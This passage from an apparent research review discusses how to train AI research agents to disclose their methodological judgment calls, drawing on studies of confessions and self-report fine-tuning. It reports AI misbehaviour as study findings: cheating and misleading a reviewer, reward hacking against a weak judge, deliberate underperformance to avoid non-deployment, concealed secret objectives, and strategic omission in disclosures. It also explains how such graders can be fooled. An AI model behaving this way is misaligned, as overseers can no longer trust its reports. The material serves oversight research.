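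Twenty-eight experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents also beat the best of those ideas on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues say, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' score is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

The study also made disclosure compulsory. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper setting out its method, data and settings, and the software froze the paper before any results existed. A monitor compared the paper with the code. It rejected the method, which then received no score, if the two differed materially or if the paper left out a detail needed to reproduce the run. However, the rule did not require agents to disclose the other options they could have defended, so a reader could repeat the work without learning which choices mattered.

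Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, much as agents did in InnovationEval. In eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. These are only the cases the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to evade it.

The two papers are compatible because Chen and colleagues chose problems with measurable answers and warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research. The practical question is whether a developer can write a test of disclosure whose results are as hard to dispute as those of a hidden benchmark.

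### How confessions work

The best-known attempt to train for candor directly is described in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). A confession is a second output in which a model reports where its work fell short and what was uncertain. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce confessions as follows:

1. The model answers the user's request, and graders score the answer in the usual way.
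2. A system message then asks for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have satisfied, and says whether it satisfied each one. In a separate field, it lists any uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgment calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession on whether the list of instructions is complete, whether the assessment is accurate, and whether it covers the uncertainties.
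5. The confession's score never affects the score for the answer.

The last step lets a model cheat on a task, keep any reward it earned by cheating, and earn more by admitting it. If the model lost the first reward by confessing, it would learn not to confess.

A model could still try to fool the confession's grader, but *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) argues that this is usually harder than telling the truth. Suppose a programming task is so difficult that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the task's grader. The model will learn the trick. Suppose a false confession would also fool its grader half the time. An honest confession can point to the line of code that contains the trick, which the grader can easily check. As long as the grader accepts honest confessions more than half the time, an honest confession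 gets more reward on average than a false one.

OpenAI tested this by training a model against a deliberately weak judge. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these failures. The same judge also graded the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until they disclosed nearly every failure. Even a poor judge can check a confession that identifies a particular sentence as not having 12 words.

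OpenAI reports that, on average across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model misbehaved and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all runs, so the model would have failed to confess a larger share of its misbehavior. If it misbehaved in 30% of runs, for example, that share would be about 15%.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had done nothing wrong, the training made little difference, because even before it the model rarely accused itself falsely. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed an instruction and less likely to say only that it was unsure. This may reflect more careful checking as much as greater honesty, but either would help an overseer.

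The results got worse on one test, in which the model learned that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50% and gave wrong answers on purpose. In most of the apparent failures, the trained model admitted that its answers were wrong but didn't say why it had given them. In a discussion of the post, Barak and colleagues agreed that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why it did it, and said that the method needed more study before deployment. The same weakness would affect the "Reason" field of a decision log.

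### Self-report fine-tuning

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) made GPT-4.1 much more candid by training it on a very small dataset. They wrote two short conversations for each of 385 school-level factual questions, one in which the model answers correctly and one in which it answers wrongly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. Training on all 770 conversations taught the model both to make occasional mistakes and to admit them.

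The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective and strict instructions to hide it. In one task, the model had to book travel for a group of visitors, and its secret objective was to choose only American Airlines, although other flights were far cheaper. Afterward, the researchers asked the model about its objectives.

| | Original GPT-4.1 | After self-report fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
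| Detecting that there was a secret objective (F1) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the objective revealed, by task | 0% | 28% to 100% |

The original model always denied afterward that it had a secret objective. The trained model almost always admitted it, and when it had no secret objective, it claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases. The training did not make the model less likely to pursue the secret objective.

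Some of the effect may come from the trained model following system instructions less often. When a user's instruction conflicted with a higher-priority system instruction, the original model followed the system instruction 72% of the time and the trained model 61%. The order to keep the secret was also a system instruction, so a model that ignores more of these will reveal more secrets. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause.

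The follow-up experiments are the most useful part for anyone who wants to train disclosure. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model learned only to admit wrong answers that someone else had written into the conversation. It had to learn to admit mistakes that it was itself inclined to make. Another experiment used very hard questions on which the model was confidently wrong. Training it to correctly call those answers false produced almost no general honesty, while training it to say what it mistakenly believed restored much of the effect.

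### Whether either method carries over to judgment calls

Both methods should help with choices that an agent knows about and leaves out. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a confession might well have led it to disclose its unreported reruns, because it had already put the problem into words.

Confessions may miss choices that the agent never noticed. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realized it had made a mistake. An agent that drops incomplete rows by habit, without considering any other treatment, is in a similar position, and arguably a worse one, since it has made no mistake to discover. The confession's list of instructions won't help, because a judgment call breaks no instruction. Disclosure therefore depends on the field for uncertainties, and neither of OpenAI's posts reports how completely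 the model filled it in.

Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a confession may answer the questions on its form but miss issues that nobody knew to ask about. They also tested whether a monitor could use confessions to tell if some factor, such as a hint, had influenced a model's answer. In many cases, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the model's visible reasoning. This result is discouraging for judgment calls, since an opinion in a prompt can influence an agent's methods without the agent breaking any rule.

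The argument that honesty is easier to verify also weakens, because a grader can check one admitted choice by reading one line of code but can't confirm that a list of choices is complete without auditing the whole run. A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues gave an example of subtle tampering in which the grader has a 0.1% chance of noticing that the model left something out, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it wrong. In that case, the model does better by admitting a few trivial faults and omitting the serious one.

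Let *q* be the chance that the grader notices an omission, *e* the chance that it wrongly rejects an honest disclosure, and *L* the penalty for a detected omission. An accepted confession earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. Honesty then earns 1 − *e* on average, omission earns 1 − *q*(1 + *L*), and honesty pays when

*q*(1 + *L*) > *e*

With the commenter's figures, the penalty has to be more than 49 times the reward. If an audit raises the chance of detection to 10%, honesty is the better strategy even without a penalty. Barak replied that OpenAI was working on both detection and the penalty, by exploring ways to give the judge more computing power than the model and by adding a heavy penalty for confessions that omit tampering or judgment calls. For judgment calls, better detection is probably more important, since a model learns very little from a penalty that is almost never applied.

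There is also evidence that a model can lose the ability to list a habit as it acquires it. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained a model to avoid certain ingredients in recipes. Compliance rose from 4% to 90%, but the model's score for explicitly reporting the constraints fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. The starting score was so low that it had little room to fall. Even so, an agent trained to handle missing data in a fixed way may do so reliably without ever listing it as a choice. The failure was specific to listing constraints on request, since the model still seemed to have some access to what it had learned. An overseer may therefore learn more from pointed questions, such as "What did you do with incomplete rows?", than from a general request for judgment calls.

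If a developer finds a choice in the code that the agent didn't notice and trains the agent to call it a judgment call, the agent learns to state something it doesn't believe. When Li and colleagues trained a model in that way, the honesty mostly failed to generalize. A possible remedy, though this is a conjecture, is to show the agent the alternative and its result first, so that it believes there was a choice by the time it writes the disclosure. A developer might also be satisfied with less than general honesty, because an agent that mentions missing data out of habit is still more useful than one that never does.

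### Three possible training signals

Nobody seems to have published a study that trains research agents to disclose their judgment calls and measures whether they do. Auditors' methods could supply the training signal, but training on them would also reward agents for exploiting each method's weaknesses.

**Choices extracted from the code.** A grader can compare the choices in an agent's code with those in its report, as Balaji and colleagues did, and penalize the agent for any omissions. This works on ordinary tasks and covers choices the agent never noticed. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) includes a prompt that could do some of the labeling. The prompt instructs a model to extract the material assumptions from a report and its query log, treat each underlying decision as one item, and support each with an exact quotation. The model may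 not use or predict the results of sensitivity checks, so the list can't depend on which choices turned out to matter.

An agent could satisfy such a grader with vague sentences that seem to cover everything, or hide its choices in a software library's defaults, where the grader may not recognize them. The labels would also contain mistakes, and an agent trained on them would partly learn the quirks of the model that linked code to prose. Above all, the code doesn't show which choices are material, so training on this signal alone would reward long lists of choices.

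**Planted forks** let a developer reward an agent for reporting a choice that a grader would otherwise be unlikely to find. This approach comes closest to the fixed tests that Chen and colleagues used. It is also a form of generalization in Bowkis and colleagues' sense, since the developer hopes the agent will also report its choices at forks nobody planted.

The agent may instead learn to recognize the planted forks. If most of them involve missing data, it will learn to write about missing data. Chen and colleagues found that training methods tuned on a single benchmark didn't generalize, so a developer should vary the forks widely and keep whole types out of training. For example, the developer could train an agent on exclusions and missing values, then test it on standard errors. Even then, the tasks inherit the assumptions of whatever generated them, as *Discovery Foundation Models*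 warns of synthetic research in general. A fork the developer would never think of won't appear in training or the test.

The grader can use **reruns**, either changing one choice at a time, as an auditor would, or running the same agent many times and looking for the choices that differ between runs with different verdicts. Of the three signals, only reruns measure materiality on real tasks, but they are expensive. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 20 reruns of each of 10,000 training tasks would cost about $336,000. A developer could rerun a sample of tasks and train a cheaper model to predict which choices matter in the rest.

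If the agent proposes the alternatives to its own methodological choices, it can pick ones that barely change the result and report that the result is robust. It could also write code that breaks when anyone changes a setting. An independent model should therefore propose the alternatives, and a failed rerun should count against the agent if its own code caused the failure.

### A reward that penalizes both omission and padding

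Rewarding an agent only for disclosure recall would teach it to disclose everything. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studied the related problem of when an AI system should show a person extra information before a decision. The best policy shows it only when the expected improvement in the decision is above a threshold. On benchmark data, a learned version of this policy did better than both showing everything and showing nothing. In two studies with people, the benefit varied by task.

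A simple score for disclosure with the same property is

score = −(material choices omitted or misdescribed) − *c* × (immaterial choices presented as important)

where *c* is the cost of one unnecessary item relative to one missed material choice. The best possible score is zero. An agent should then disclose a choice whenever the chance that it is material is above *c* / (1 + *c*).

Take the earlier example of a run with 40 choices, five of them material.

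| Disclosure | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| All 40 choices | 0 | −3.5 | −8.75 |
| Eight choices: three material ones stated correctly, one misdescribed, four immaterial | −2 | −2.4 | −3 |
| Exactly the five material choices | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When padding carries no penalty, listing everything scores as well as a perfect disclosure. If an agent can't tell which choices are material, each of the 40 has a 5 in 40 chance, or 12.5%, of being material. When *c* is 0.1, the threshold for listing a choice is about 9%, so the agent lists all 40. When *c* is 0.25, the threshold is 20%, so it lists none. No value of *c* makes an uninformed agent useful, but with either positive value the agent gains by testing the alternatives to learn which choices matter. It needs enough compute to run these tests, and the developer shouldn't penalize it for the reruns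 by more than it gains from a better disclosure. Where a missed choice would be dangerous, a low *c* is safer, because an overseer can at least search a long list.

The score contains only penalties because an agent rewarded for each material choice it disclosed could score higher by making its analysis fragile and then describing the fragility in detail. The commenter who raised the problem of subtle tampering proposed a large bonus for the worst thing a model accurately confesses, which could have the same effect. A developer who wants serious omissions to count for more can penalize hiding a choice that reverses the conclusion more heavily than hiding one that slightly widens an interval.

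The grader should also count each choice as one item, however many sentences describe it. Otherwise the agent could split one choice into three entries or combine three into one. A disclosure should count as correct only if it states what result the alternative would have given, or that the agent didn't test it. The grader shouldn't penalize extra entries in the decision log, because the overseer reads the log only when looking for something.

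OpenAI's separation of rewards is worth keeping, but it creates a problem for research reports. If the agent discloses its judgment calls in a separate output, it can leave them out of the main report, and an overseer who reads only that report won't learn about them. The software could insert the disclosure beside the claims it affects. The grader of the main report should then score the work before the disclosure is inserted, since a grader who prefers confident reports would otherwise penalize the agent for disclosing its judgment calls.

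Any auditor becomes less reliable once it supplies the reward. Training removes the omissions the auditor detects and leaves the ones it misses, as it does with human reviewers. An agent's score from that auditor could therefore keep rising while its true disclosure recall stays the same. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from their agents throughout. A developer who trains for disclosure likewise needs a separate auditor, built on a different model and with its own planted forks, whose verdicts never enter the reward.
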